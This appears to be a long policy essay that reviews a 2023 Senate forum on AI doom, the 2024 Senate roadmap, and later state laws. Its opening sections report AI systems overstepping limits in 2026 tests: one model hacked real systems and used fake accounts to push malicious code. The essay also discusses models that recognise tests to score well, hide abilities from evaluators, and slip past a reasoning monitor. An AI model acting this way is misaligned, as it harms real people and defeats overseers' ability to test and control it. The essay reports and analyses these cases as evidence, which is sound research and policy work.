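In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports.

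None of this is the event that Ng gave a 1 in 1,000 chance. People had told Claude to find hidden data, and in the four incidents Anthropic found no sign that it had any other goal or tried to escape oversight. The models were following instructions to carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It later searched about 481 million records of Claude's activity and found no other case as serious. The rate of 9 in 43 runs measures how one model behaved in one unusual exercise, so it cannot replace his estimate.

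Still, the incidents resemble Ng's own example. His imaginary system had a harmless task, cutting carbon emissions, but chose a terrible way to do it. Mythos 5 also chose harmful means to complete a task people had set, though the harm was vastly smaller. Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation supports Ng's view that a model's knowledge of what people want can restrain it, but Mythos 5's response to clues that its surroundings were real is evidence against relying on such restraint. The incidents also weaken the claim that AI is good at avoiding accidental harm, because nobody had intended to attack those companies.

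### Better scores on alignment tests

Developers have also made progress. In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, though the model sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles. Nearly all of its severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, according to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

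The improvement has not been steady. The later Mythos 5 performed unusually badly on tests for biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated version of its PyPI incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the training had not covered. This is some of the best evidence for the optimists, because it suggests developers can correct a fault without fully understanding its cause.

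However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. The improvement may come from better training, or the models may be better at recognising a test. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that a reward-seeking model would score well on any alignment test it believed was being graded. Training might then teach it only what graders want.

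Developers can also restrain a model they do not understand. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. It also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
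| Filters for cyberattacks, as used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters for dangerous actions by Claude working on its own | Would have blocked two |
| Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the other two |

The last monitor failed because it concluded from Mythos 5's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. The tests also used incidents that Anthropic already knew about. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so the results are little evidence of how well the safeguards would work against a kind of failure nobody has seen.

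### What would change minds

Casado wanted policy to rest on evidence, and he can fairly reply that the incidents happened in tests with safeguards switched off. That reply would be much weaker if a released model, with its safeguards on, caused serious damage in ordinary use while pursuing something nobody had asked for. Ng can point out that Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that continued despite such evidence, or pursued the same unrequested aim across many unrelated tasks, would make his first estimate very hard to defend.

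Bengio told the senators that he would like to be convinced that there was no need to worry. A blind audit could partly convince him. One team would train hidden goals into some models and leave others alone, and a second team would examine the models to identify which had hidden goals. The second team would need a long record of success, because even if it found the hidden goal in 20 models out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 successes without a miss. The auditors would also have to avoid accusing harmless models, and goals that arise by accident in training may be harder to find than planted ones. Bourgon would probably want more evidence, because a method that works on present models could fail on much more capable ones.

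The disagreement between Anthropic and AISI should be easier to settle. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other tendencies that a model might hide when it recognises a test. Researchers could train one copy of a newer model on documents claiming that cybersecurity exercises are always simulated, and another on documents claiming that they often run on real systems. They would then give both copies the same exercise, cut off from the internet. If both behaved equally well, that would favour Anthropic's explanation that training had improved. If the copy trained to expect a simulation behaved differently, the scores would depend on whether the model treated the exercise as real. The researchers would first have to check that the training on these documents had worked, because in some of the o3 study's tasks the models rarely recalled what their documents had said.

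## What the law should require of developers

American developers can release a model without first proving that they can control it. Bengio and Russell asked the senators to change that. Bourgon wanted governments to stop anyone from building smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe, while Ng wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

### Who must prove what

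Bengio compared a powerful AI system to a new drug, which a company may not sell until it has shown the drug is safe. Developers of potentially dangerous systems would have to present scientific evidence of safety to get the government's permission. He thought this would give companies a strong reason to invest in safety research, a reason they would lack if government inspectors had to find the faults.

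Russell pointed out that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way. He wanted the proof before release, whereas Bengio wanted it before a developer had fully trained the system. The earlier deadline could also prevent accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But the developer could not yet test the finished model and would have to rely on smaller or partly trained versions, which predict a model's overall performance better than its specific abilities.

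A drug also has a stated purpose, so a trial can count how many patients recover and how many fall ill. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and Russell conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement. He proposed starting with a few "red lines". Developers would have to prove that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. If a system crossed one of these lines, regulators would shut it down and take it off the market, and might fine the provider.

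Defamation is the easiest of these to measure. If a chatbot answers three million questions about real people without defaming anyone, the 3/*n* rule implies that its true rate of defamation could still be one in a million. A service that answers 100 million such questions a day could then defame 100 people daily. Unless Congress chose a tolerable rate, the requirement would remove every popular chatbot. A tolerable rate is hard to name for a system that copies itself onto other computers, and a model that detects that it is being tested could pass the test and misbehave later.

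The break-ins of 2026 would have violated Russell's proposed rule against AI systems hacking other people's computers. His proposal makes no exception for tests or for models that people have told to hack something, so regulators would have had to withdraw some of the most capable models of the time. A penalty that severe might make developers more careful but less willing to disclose an accident.

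Bengio also wanted regulators to have a "one-way" off-switch, presumably one that neither the developer nor the system could reverse. The switch would need strong protection, because anyone who gained access to it could shut down a system that hospitals and banks relied on.

Bourgon wanted a new federal office that could license frontier development. Until that office existed, companies would have to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had just announced within the Department of Commerce. The institute could halt development if the results revealed a national security emergency. Congress could also clarify when developers are liable for damage and make rigorous testing part of their legal duty of care, which would let a victim argue in court that a developer had failed to look for the danger.

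Bourgon had noticed a gap in Biden's executive order. Developers had to report the results of their safety tests, but it was unclear whether they had to run any, so a company could avoid having anything to report by stopping its tests.

Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 ended even that duty, and states have since passed their own laws. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes three of them in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois law in more detail in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

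| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

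These laws resemble compulsory versions of the company frameworks that Kaplan had offered as a prototype for regulation. None of them requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Illinois goes furthest because it will require outside auditors to check a company's work. How much that helps will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a company has followed its own framework, a company that promised very little could still pass.

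The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is more than $1 million a day.

### Models or uses

Ng told the senators that regulating large AI models "makes as much sense as regulating high horsepower motors". An electric motor is a technology, and blenders and electric cars are applications of it. A car's 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a blender's 2-horsepower one, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, an armed drone or laboratory machinery for making biological weapons. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors. Ng argued that a small model, like a large one, can give bad medical advice, produce disinformation or control a weapon.

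Other guests agreed with part of this. Playter asked Congress not to regulate AI as "one monolithic thing", and Fidutam wanted rules to depend on the context in which people use a system.

The comparison with motors works for harms that almost any model can cause, but some dangers arise only with more capable models, as Casagrande found with questions about biological weapons. An AI agent can also acquire new skills and decide what to do next, which a motor of any size cannot do.

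Ng defined AI technology as a system that may sit in a company's data centre, where engineers test it before any customer can use it. He thought regulation should apply when engineers build the technology into a product, which makes it an application. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so rules for applications alone would not have covered them.

Ng proposed regulating applications in tiers, based on how dangerous the use is and how many people it reaches. The federal workplace safety agency already demands more of large employers than of small ones. Ng thought a chatbot with 100 million users should likewise face stricter rules than a research project with 100, partly because the chatbot's owner can afford to comply.

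A system's reach is a sensible measure of the risk of disinformation, and it is of some use in measuring the risk of deliberate misuse. If one person in ten million wanted to commit mass murder, a service with 100 million users would have about ten such people, while the research project would almost certainly have none. But reach is a poor measure of the risk of losing control of a system, because that could happen before the system has any users.

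Bengio preferred a compute threshold, which applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. He argued that regulators must often decide before a system exists, when they can know how much computation it will use but nobody knows what it will be able to do. The most capable systems of 2023 had all needed a great deal of computation, so regulators could reasonably exempt smaller ones.

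Biden's order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Bengio expected governments to adjust any such number as methods improved. Suppose that each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of what it was the year before. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a fixed threshold would miss it. But if regulators kept lowering the threshold, the law would cover more and more of the small developers Ng wanted to protect. A training threshold also does not count the computation a model uses when it answers, although models now solve many hard problems by working on them for longer.

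In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His reasoning was close to Ng's, but he did not conclude that the state should leave models unregulated. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as Biden's order and mostly requires disclosure.

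SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure New York uses. Revenue is not the same as reach, but the threshold serves Ng's purpose of sparing companies that cannot afford lawyers. The European Union's AI Act also combines the two approaches. It sorts uses by risk and presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

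### Open weights

In his statement, Casado warned against prohibiting open-source AI. He argued that many people can check open code for flaws, and pointed out that universities can rarely afford to build large models, so they depend on those that others publish. He also thought open models would let people with many different values shape AI, instead of leaving it to a few corporations.

Ng expected openness to make AI safer. Some of the most secure software is open source, because people find its weaknesses and fix them quickly. For the same reason, he thought AI that is good at finding weaknesses would help the defenders of computer systems more than attackers. But he worried about unequal contests, such as a hostile state using advanced AI to attack a regional bank. To counter this, he wanted the government to invest in AI defences and spread good security practice.

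A fix for ordinary software works because its users want to install it. A bank will install a new version with fewer weaknesses, but a criminal who has downloaded a model with weak safeguards has no reason to replace it with a safer one, and the developer cannot recall the old copy.

Bengio reported that researchers had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 with little effort and for a few hundred dollars. Russell also feared that open models would make misuse cheaper. He cited an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign against the United States, which cost about $20 million, would now cost around $1,000. The estimate does not measure whether such a campaign would change anyone's vote. Fidutam worried that individuals would use large models to create and release hazardous systems of their own, a danger it called "technohacking".

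Bengio wrote that governments know where uranium is and must also know where very advanced models are. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can say how many copies exist or how people use them. Publication also weakens controls on computation, because building something dangerous takes far less computation when people start from a finished model. He accepted that openness has benefits, but wanted a regulator, rather than the head of the company that made it, to decide whether to publish a powerful frontier model.

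Russell would have allowed open models if every copy registered itself and contained code that let a regulator shut it down. But anyone who can change a model and the software that runs it can also remove that code. Unless chips blocked unregistered copies from running, his condition would amount to a ban. Russell had outlined a proposal for such hardware in his July testimony. California's legislators faced the same difficulty with SB 1047, and limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

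In his closing statement, Schumer listed the benefits of openness among the points he thought everyone could agree on. He said that competition in the open-source community could help make AI safer if leading developers took "a more modular and open approach". Bengio and Russell had argued in writing that openness would make the most capable systems more dangerous, so they probably did not agree. Two weeks later, Axios' *AI Insight Forums in review* (2023) reported that legislators were still working out how open and closed models differed.

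Evidence since then partly supports each side. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Some attackers used cheap open models, as Bengio and Russell had feared. Others bought illicit access to models, so a ban on open weights would not have stopped them. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

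Open models have also helped safety research, as Casado said they would. Transluce's demonstration relied on a version of Llama, and the study of reward-seeking relied on gpt-oss-120b. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat was useful to the researchers, but it also shows how easily outsiders can train an open model to behave badly.

So far, the known harm from open models looks more like ordinary crime than catastrophe, and the benefits to research are real. This favours publishing models whose worst likely misuse would cause damage that society could survive and repair. It is a much weaker argument for publishing a model that could give a terrorist substantial help with a pandemic virus, because a developer can delay publication but cannot undo it. A regulator could require a period of closed use before publication, which would give outsiders time to test the model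 and defenders time to prepare.

### Who would gain from the rules

Ng thought that licences and burdensome reporting rules would let large companies "pull up the ladder" behind them. Casado expected "incumbent behemoths" to exploit a licensing system in the same way. Both were describing regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to serve itself.

Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea, and the written statements give some reasons to reject it. Two professors and the head of a nonprofit, none of whom sells a frontier model, asked for the strictest rules. Kaplan and Mądry, the two guests from leading laboratories, requested no legislation.

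Still, Ng and Casado had some basis for their concern about regulatory capture. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models. Axios still listed regulatory capture among the risks after all nine forums were over.

A rule can also favour large companies even if everyone who proposes it is sincere. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue pays 1% of its revenue, while one with $10 million pays half. The revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws deal with most of this problem, but a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a very dangerous model and still escape the heaviest duties. A threshold based on spending would be harder to avoid, since training a frontier model is expensive whether or not anyone buys it.

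### An international coalition and the race with China

Bourgon wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to build it. The ban would last until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe to proceed, and until developers could protect such systems from thieves and careless users. He proposed to enforce it through advanced chips, in several steps:

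- The government would keep a registry of these chips, recording where they are, who owns them, what they are for and how many are working together.
- The Department of Commerce would get more money to stop smuggling, and the United States and its allies would tighten export controls on countries outside the coalition.
- Congress would pay for research into ways of checking whether a group of chips is training AI.
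- Eventually, the members would confine all frontier chips to a limited number of large sites under common monitoring, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces.

The last step is the hardest to imagine, because armies would have to accept limits on a technology that might decide a war. But exempting armies would let the most dangerous users continue, and every member would suspect the others of using the exemption.

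The coalition would also have to decide what counts as a consensus. Bourgon thought alignment might take several generations of research, and he and Ng would be unlikely to accept the same evidence that it was finished. A long ban would also delay AI's benefits. Titus feared that even restrictions limited to AI in biology would lead to deaths. The delay will be acceptable to someone who thinks extinction is the most likely alternative, but not to someone who shares Ng's estimate of one in ten million.

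Russell was hopeful about an international agreement, because every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control. He cited the agreements on nuclear safety and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. CFCs were an easier case, since companies found substitutes and no country could gain a military advantage by cheating. Bengio suggested denying countries access to the AI supply chain if they refused to sign. No coalition of the kind Bourgon described exists in late 2026.

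Casado worried about the opposite danger, that restraint would hand the lead to China. He wrote that the United States would lose "hard power" in cybersecurity, intelligence and war, and "soft power" over the values that shape AI around the world. Playter expected his company's toughest long-term rivals to be Chinese, and had seen Chinese firms become leaders in the commercial drone market. A video of US Marines testing a Chinese-made robot dog armed with a rocket launcher had also surprised him. He warned that American discussions such as the forum would be irrelevant if the technology came ready-made from overseas.

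These are good reasons for the United States not to stop alone, but they are not reasons to reject an agreement that also binds China. How much the race matters also depends on the earlier dispute about whether people can control smarter-than-human AI. Winning would bring no benefit if Bourgon is right that whoever builds it first will lose control of it, but if people can control it, coming second could be very harmful.

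Casado's aims of keeping America ahead of China and publishing American models also conflict, because Chinese developers can download those models as easily as anyone else. A defender of openness can reply that a country gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its models. By that measure, Casado was right to worry about soft power, because the best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, although they are some months behind the best closed American ones.

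With a lead that short, the timing of safety checks matters a great deal. A two-month check before release delays each model by two months, but the delay does not grow if developers train the next model during the check. If developers must wait two months for permission to train each model, as Bengio's proposal might require, the delay could reach ten months after five generations. Congress could shorten this delay by letting developers submit evidence while they prepare the next training run.

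### What governments should be able to find out

Omaar's proposed institute would only have watched for AGI and left others to build safer AI. She distinguished it from an international laboratory, proposed by a researcher at DeepMind and his colleagues, that would have its own engineers and large computers and work on safety directly. Her institute would be cheaper and easier to set up, but she suggested that companies could take part voluntarily, and a company close to AGI would have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet. The institute might therefore depend on whistleblowers, whom California now protects.

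Ng wanted a law that gave government agencies, academics and journalists access to information from any company that delivers content to a large audience. They could then investigate, for example, whether chatbots that play a boyfriend or girlfriend manipulate users for profit. He thought many of the problems with social media had been exposed by whistleblowers or luck, and he did not want to rely on either. For years, YouTube's recommendation system had amplified hateful content without most YouTube employees realising it.

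Ng also asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Energy, partly because AI engineers are expensive to hire. Bourgon wanted more research on tests for dangerous abilities, and suggested paying for it through NIST or setting up a system of outside auditors. The two men disagreed about extinction about as much as any of the guests, but both proposed funding NIST for similar work.

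Haven, who distrusted predictions about AGI, agreed with Bourgon that testing should be compulsory. She also wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data, so that others could spot material that might help someone make a chemical weapon. She wanted the public as well as experts to take part in decisions, so developers would have to consult the communities their systems affect, from the design of a system to its retirement, and in some cases put the public's wishes ahead of their own business interests.

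Compulsory disclosure therefore had support from people who disagreed about almost everything else, which may help explain why states have managed to pass it. The three state laws mostly address the dangers of frontier models, as Bourgon wanted. They do much less to make the large platforms that worried Ng more transparent, or to give the public the say that Haven asked for.

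## How much of the concern reached the Senate roadmap

Schumer ended the forum with four points on which he thought everyone could agree. In his closing statement, Schumer put them in this order:

- AI promised great benefits if people managed it properly, but "if left unchecked" it posed immediate and long-term risks.
- Competition among open-source developers could make AI safer, provided the leading companies were more open themselves.
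- Congress had to "create and enforce guardrails" so that unscrupulous companies would not start a race to the bottom. The guardrails had to cover bias and disinformation as well as the long-term risks.
- Research on alignment was "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems", and the federal government should help make sure it happened quickly and in the United States.

The last point, that research could decrease existential risk, assumed that such a risk exists. Ng can't have agreed with it as worded, because he had written that he saw no plausible path to extinction. The third point was the most demanding, because enforcing guardrails requires a law. The hosts' roadmap, published five months later, did not use the word "alignment" or set any enforceable rule for frontier models, though it did ask committees to look into several such rules.

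### From one big law to many committees

That afternoon, at the close of the ninth and last forum, Schumer said that Congress would now draft "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation", which he called exceedingly ambitious (Lazzaro, 2023, *2023's most pleasant surprise*). But the four hosts were already planning to hand the work to committees. Rounds told Axios that they had "five or six" bills in mind but declined to name them, because he thought committees would be less willing to work on a bill if the hosts had already claimed it. Schumer added that he did not expect to legislate in every area.

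Rounds was not worried that the European Union was about to finish its AI Act first, because he expected European regulation to drive developers to the United States. He did not want American regulation to then drive them to the country's adversaries. According to the Washington Examiner, Young mainly asked that day for a way to measure degrees of risk.

On 24 January 2024, about seven weeks after the forum, Young said it was fair to expect several smaller bills instead of one comprehensive law, The Washington Times (2024) reported. On 29 February he estimated that the main committees would start marking up AI bills (amending and voting on them) "in March or April", according to Nextgov's *Senate committees to start marking up AI bills soon, senator says* (2024).

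In the interview with Casado that appeared in March, Young said his colleagues had come out of the forums accepting that they needed to regulate, but with "a light touch approach" that would not hold back an industry in which the United States led. He saw no need to rush because Congress could learn more as companies released new versions. He called this "sort of a wait-and-see approach".

He was one of the four hosts, and he also credited the forums with helping to "keep certain colleagues honest" who might otherwise have moved aggressively to regulate. He thought people tended to "catastrophize" whole technologies when they should have been looking at particular outcomes. With rare exceptions, he preferred laws that forbid harmful behaviour whatever technology someone uses. But when asked about p(doom) in the same interview, he did not dismiss every doomsday scenario.

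Young said he expected Congress to agree soon on putting AI expertise in the White House and every agency, and on investing in people and equipment for national security. None of these measures dealt with loss of control. He was speaking at an investment firm's conference, so he had some reason to emphasize light regulation, but the roadmap largely matched what he had told the investors.

### The words that went missing

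The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, as the four hosts called themselves, published the roadmap on 15 May 2024. The roadmap's chapters largely follow the topics of the forums. The chapter corresponding to the eighth forum, officially "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", is titled "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

| Word | Times in the roadmap | Where |
|---|---|---|
| "existential" | 1 | Summary of the eighth forum, in the appendix |
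| "catastrophic" | 1 | The same sentence |
| "extinction" | 0 | |
| "alignment" | 0 | |
| "AGI" | 6 | Chapter on national security |
| "doomsday" | 2 | Introduction, and the summary of the eighth forum |

The roadmap's introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that led the senators to form their group. Alignment appears only as a verb, in the summary's description of the eighth forum as partly about AI systems that "align with democratic values". This is different from whether a system does what its developers intend.

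Word counts are a crude measure, though, and the passages themselves are better evidence. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), a collection of reactions from the day after publication, includes a complaint from Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, that the word "bias" occurs only three times, two of them in the appendix. Judged by word counts, the senators cared twice as much about AGI as about discrimination, but the chapter on high-impact uses doesn't support that conclusion.

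### Testing and release

The roadmap's chapter on risk takes up little more than a page. It begins by encouraging companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". The industry would write these standards, and a company that ignored them would face no penalty. The advice also applies only to release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his long commentary *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, doubted that the senators were ready to ask about dangers that arise before release. The Hugging Face break-in later became an example of such a danger.

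The senators then noted that some experts wanted to regulate AI by computation and others by use, and asked committees to consider a third kind of regime, one that "focuses on the capabilities of AI systems". A model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen might escape a compute threshold if its developer used little computation to train it, or escape use-based rules if the developer sells it as a tutor. Under a capability-based regime, the developer would face strict rules in both cases because of what the model can do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks work roughly this way, except that the companies set the rules themselves.

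Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security liked this approach for biology. She told Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, that rules aimed at specific capabilities would not affect most AI and biotechnology research. But such rules work only if someone can measure the capabilities, so the senators asked committees to explore "proxy metrics that may be used in the interim" where tests are not good enough. Computation is the obvious proxy, which brought Bengio's threshold back as a temporary measure.

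Mowshowitz thought that relying on tests was the most likely way for the whole plan to fail badly. He listed more than a dozen ways a test could miss a dangerous ability. The testers might write poor instructions or lack software tools that a determined user would add. The developer might have trained the model to fail that particular test while leaving the broader ability intact. The model might recognise the test and hide its abilities. He wanted developers to use tests, but not to trust a reassuring result from a model large enough to advance the state of the art.

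The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposed covering such gaps with several thresholds. A model would need an independent audit and a licence if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, had more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), learned from more than 2 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or scored above a set level on a test. The institute offered these figures as examples.

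Such thresholds are hard to choose. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the smallest Llama 3 model of April 2024, needs about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is only 7% of the computation threshold, but the training data is more than seven times the token threshold. The developer would therefore need a licence, even though the institute wanted to spare companies that could not afford to train the most powerful systems.

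On compulsory testing, the senators asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". The wording leaves open whether the developer, an outside auditor or the government would run the tests, and what would happen if a model failed. On open weights, they asked committees to investigate the "different product release choices", from closed to fully open. The senators took no side, although Schumer had suggested in December that openness could help safety. They dealt with long-term risk in a single phrase, asking that any regime consider "short-, medium-, and long-term risks", and did not rank the three.

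### AGI, biological weapons and secret models

All six mentions of AGI are in the chapter on national security. In the first, the senators acknowledged that American intelligence agencies monitor AI developed by adversaries, including AGI, and asked committees to consider a law to strengthen that work and make sure it continues. This is close to what Hannas and Chang had asked for, but it covers only foreign developers, and the companies nearest to AGI were American. For those companies, the senators suggested only exploring whether a centre was needed where AI companies and the government could share information about risks.

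The other five mentions come in one paragraph. The senators recognised a "significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about AGI and a lack of agreement on what it is. They then gave committees four tasks:

1. Define AGI better, with the help of experts.
2. Describe how likely it is that someone will develop it.
3. Describe how large the resulting risks would be.
4. Develop "an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis".

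These questions are better than the one Schumer asked in December because they separate the likelihood of AGI from the size of the risks. They still leave out Russell's main concern, which was how much a particular law would change the danger.

The order of the tasks is also a problem. Policy comes last, so committees could wait forever if experts never agree on a definition. The Future of Life Institute argued that a definition is worth having but should not be a precondition for policy, because risk grows gradually with ability rather than starting at a fixed threshold. The break-ins of 2026 support this, since people could see that Mythos 5 had done something dangerous without deciding whether it was AGI.

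It is also unclear who was supposed to do the work. The senators gave it to "the relevant committees" without naming any or setting a deadline, although their introduction said that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". They were more precise about other inquiries. For example, they supported a report from the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, on which federal laws and regulations affect innovation in AI. They could have asked for a similar report on AGI.

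The senators wrote about weapons with much less hesitation, stating as a fact that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons". Their priorities for emergency defence spending included work to assess and reduce AI-enhanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and tools for the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate models. The same list supports more use of AI in chemical and biological synthesis, with safeguards, a balance that Titus would probably have welcomed. The imagined attacker differs from those in the forum's papers. Casagrande had studied what might hold back a person who lacked knowledge, and Ng had written about terrorists, but the senators wrote of keeping "adversaries" from obtaining what they would need for an "AI-enhanced bioweapon program", which sounds more like a state.

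The senators' most drastic idea, near the end of the chapter, was to ask committees to work out when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, "using approaches such as how DOE treats Restricted Data". DOE is the Department of Energy, and Restricted Data is mainly information about nuclear weapons, which American law treats as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. The developer of a model classified this way could not publish its weights, and Mowshowitz wondered whether staff at the leading laboratories would need security clearances. This would go further than Bengio's proposal to let a regulator decide on publication. But the senators were concerned with theft by a rival country, and classifying a model would not stop it from escaping the control of the people cleared to use it.

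### What became of the guests' proposals

The table compares the forum's main proposals with the roadmap. "Adopted" means the senators recommended something close to the proposal, since the roadmap had no legal force. "Question" means they asked committees to consider, explore or investigate the proposal.

| Proposal at the forum | Result | The roadmap's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for testing AI (Bourgon, Ng) | Adopted | Funding for "AI testing and evaluation infrastructure and the U.S. AI Safety Institute" |
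| Research on alignment (Schumer's closing statement) | Adopted in broader terms | "R&D efforts that address the risks posed by various AI system capabilities" |
| Measuring what AI adds to the danger of biological weapons (Casagrande, Titus) | Adopted | "Assessment and mitigation" of AI-enhanced threats |
| Better enforcement of export controls on chips (Bourgon) | Adopted | "necessary personnel and capabilities for prompt, effective action" |
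| A national robotics strategy (Playter) | Adopted in part | "a coordinated interagency initiative" |
| Publicly funded laboratories in several democracies (Bengio) | Adopted in part | "international AI research institutes", with no mention of defence against rogue AI |
| Compulsory testing (Bourgon, Haven) | Question | "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" |
| A compute threshold (Bengio) | Question | "proxy metrics that may be used in the interim" |
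| Stricter rules for riskier uses (Ng) | Question | "if necessary", requirements on "high-risk uses of AI" |
| A regulator's decision on open weights (Bengio) | Question | "Investigate the policy implications of different product release choices" |
| An agreed definition of AGI (Omaar) | Question | "better define AGI in consultation with experts" |
| Monitoring China's progress (Hannas and Chang) | Question | "consider legislation to bolster this effort" |
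| Ways to check what chips are doing (Bourgon) | Question | "the feasibility of options to implement on-chip security mechanisms" |
| Clearer liability for developers (Bourgon) | Question | "whether there is a need for additional standards" |
| Disclosure of training data (Haven) | Question | "whether there is a need for transparency requirements" |
| Proof of safety, or a licence, before release (Bengio, Russell, Bourgon) | Absent | Companies should meet "industry standards" |
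| Red lines and an off-switch for regulators (Russell, Bengio) | Absent | The nearest passage concerns banning some "potential uses" |
| A registry of advanced chips (Bourgon) | Absent | None |
| An international ban on smarter-than-human AI (Bourgon) | Absent | Only "bilateral and multilateral agreements on AI", with no stated aim |

The adopted proposals would mostly pay for research, equipment and staff. None would let an official stop an American company from releasing a model in the United States. The roadmap omits the proposals that would have granted that power most directly, and it leaves compulsory testing, which might have led to it, as a question. The sceptics did not simply win, since Ng's tiers of regulation did not do much better than Bengio's threshold. The senators put off nearly every decision that would have imposed a duty on someone.

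The roadmap set no budget even for the research it adopted. The senators wanted federal spending on civilian AI to reach at least $32 billion a year, but did not divide the sum among their many priorities, so most of it could go to chips and very little to safety. Jalonick (2024), covering the release, reported the total as at least $32 billion over three years. The schedule in the roadmap's appendix is $8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026, which comes to $56 billion over the first three years.

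### Where the ideas came from

A match between a guest's paper and the roadmap does not prove the guest had any influence. The seventeen guests were about a ninth of the more than 150 experts who attended the series, and many of their ideas were already in circulation. Russell wrote that his forum statement drew partly on his testimony to the July hearing.

For some passages, another origin is at least as likely:

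- **Spending:** The target of $32 billion came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and everyone at the second forum endorsed its recommended levels.
- **The AI Safety Institute:** The Biden administration had announced it before the eighth forum met, so Bourgon was asking Congress to support something that already existed.
- **Computation:** Biden's executive order had used a compute threshold in October, so the senators did not need Bengio to tell them about the idea.
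- **Biological weapons:** Amodei had raised them in July. The senators also referred committees to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, on which Young sat with Titus. Titus could have influenced Young there without saying a word at the forum.

The passages on AGI and chips are even harder to trace because senators held a forum on national security that afternoon. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission that proposed the $32 billion, attended it. So did Greg Allen, who studies chip export controls at a Washington think tank, and Anna Puglisi, who worked at the same Georgetown centre as Chang. The request to keep watching foreign work on AGI could have come from Chang in the morning, Puglisi in the afternoon, or the intelligence agencies, which had briefed senators that summer.

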